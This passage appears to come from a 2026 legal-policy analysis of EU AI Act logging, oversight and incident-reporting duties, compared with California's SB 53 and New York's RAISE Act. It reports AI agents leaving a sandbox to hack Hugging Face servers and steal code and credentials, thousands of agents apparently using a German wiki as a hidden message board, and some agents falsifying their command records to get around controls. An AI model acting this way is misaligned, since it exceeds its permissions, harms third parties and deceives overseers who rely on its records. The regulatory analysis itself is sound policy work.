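The log may not explain why the dispatcher accepted the rank. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. In this case, the log could show that the dispatcher accepted the rank but not whether anyone had told them they could change it.

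### Whether the law favours records over prevention

The Act's precise requirements support the criticism that it favours after-the-fact records. It sets a minimum time for storing logs and maximum times for reporting incidents, but no maximum time for detecting them. A provider could store detailed logs that nobody reads for weeks and still comply with Article 12, though it or the deployer might then violate the duties to monitor.

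But the criticism leaves out Articles 14 and 15, which are meant to be preventive. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match, which is an inline check. It also requires oversight to be "effective" and to suit the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a stop button is not effective oversight of an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, and that such an agent needs an automatic check before it acts. No regulator has been able to test this reading, because the duty does not apply yet.

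A single detection limit would not suit every system. One minute would be far too slow for a surgical robot and needlessly expensive for software that screens job applications over several weeks. Standards for particular products could set different limits, which is another reason their delay matters. Without them, a deployer has to work out what "effective" means, and may learn only after an incident that it got this wrong.

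### Whether the July intrusion had to be reported

The general-purpose models behind the Hugging Face intrusion come under Article 55. It requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines in Article 73 don't apply to these models as such, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that article doesn't cover them.

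In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Anselm Küsters argues that the intrusion probably falls outside even the Article 55 duty. He notes that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. OpenAI was still testing the model responsible for most of the attack internally and had not released it. Küsters considers this a structural gap, because companies carry out the most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He compares it with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing.

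Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, reach the opposite conclusion about this incident, but warn that companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI may have had to report this one on at least two grounds. First, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so if it was already on the market, the incident was not confined to an unreleased model. Second, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the attack involved Hugging Face's real servers. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to leave the sandbox.

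Even without the exemption, the duty to report would apply only if the incident counted as serious. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and credentials don't clearly fit any of these categories. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. It adds that OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems.

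OpenAI did inform the Commission about the July hacking. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official says that OpenAI and Anthropic each described their hacking incidents to the Commission before the public learned of them. OpenAI also filed an incident report after thousands of its agents apparently used a German wiki as a message board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Neither disclosure proves that OpenAI had a duty to report, since it could have reported as a precaution.

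The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, while lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. The AI Office may ask how a company protects the models it has already released even if testing is exempt, so the requests don't settle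 that dispute.

### Reporting in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred.

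SB 53 can apply to a model before its release, which avoids the exemption that Küsters criticises. But its definition of an incident is narrow in another way, because it includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody died or was injured in July. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to consider this category, because some of its agents falsified their command records.

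A shorter deadline would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because the agents' last recorded action in the campaign against it was on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion. Counted from that connection on 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. The 72-hour limit could still have helped other companies by giving them 12 more days to check whether agents had stolen their credentials too.

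These laws require companies to report incidents but give little guidance on how to detect them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST (2026) examined current practice through three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance. A summary by the consultancy iason lists obstacles including logs scattered across different systems, a shortage of experts and a lack of reliable data on which outputs were wrong. This lack of data would make a legal limit on detection delay hard to enforce, because a regulator can't measure how late a company detected a failure without knowing when it occurred.
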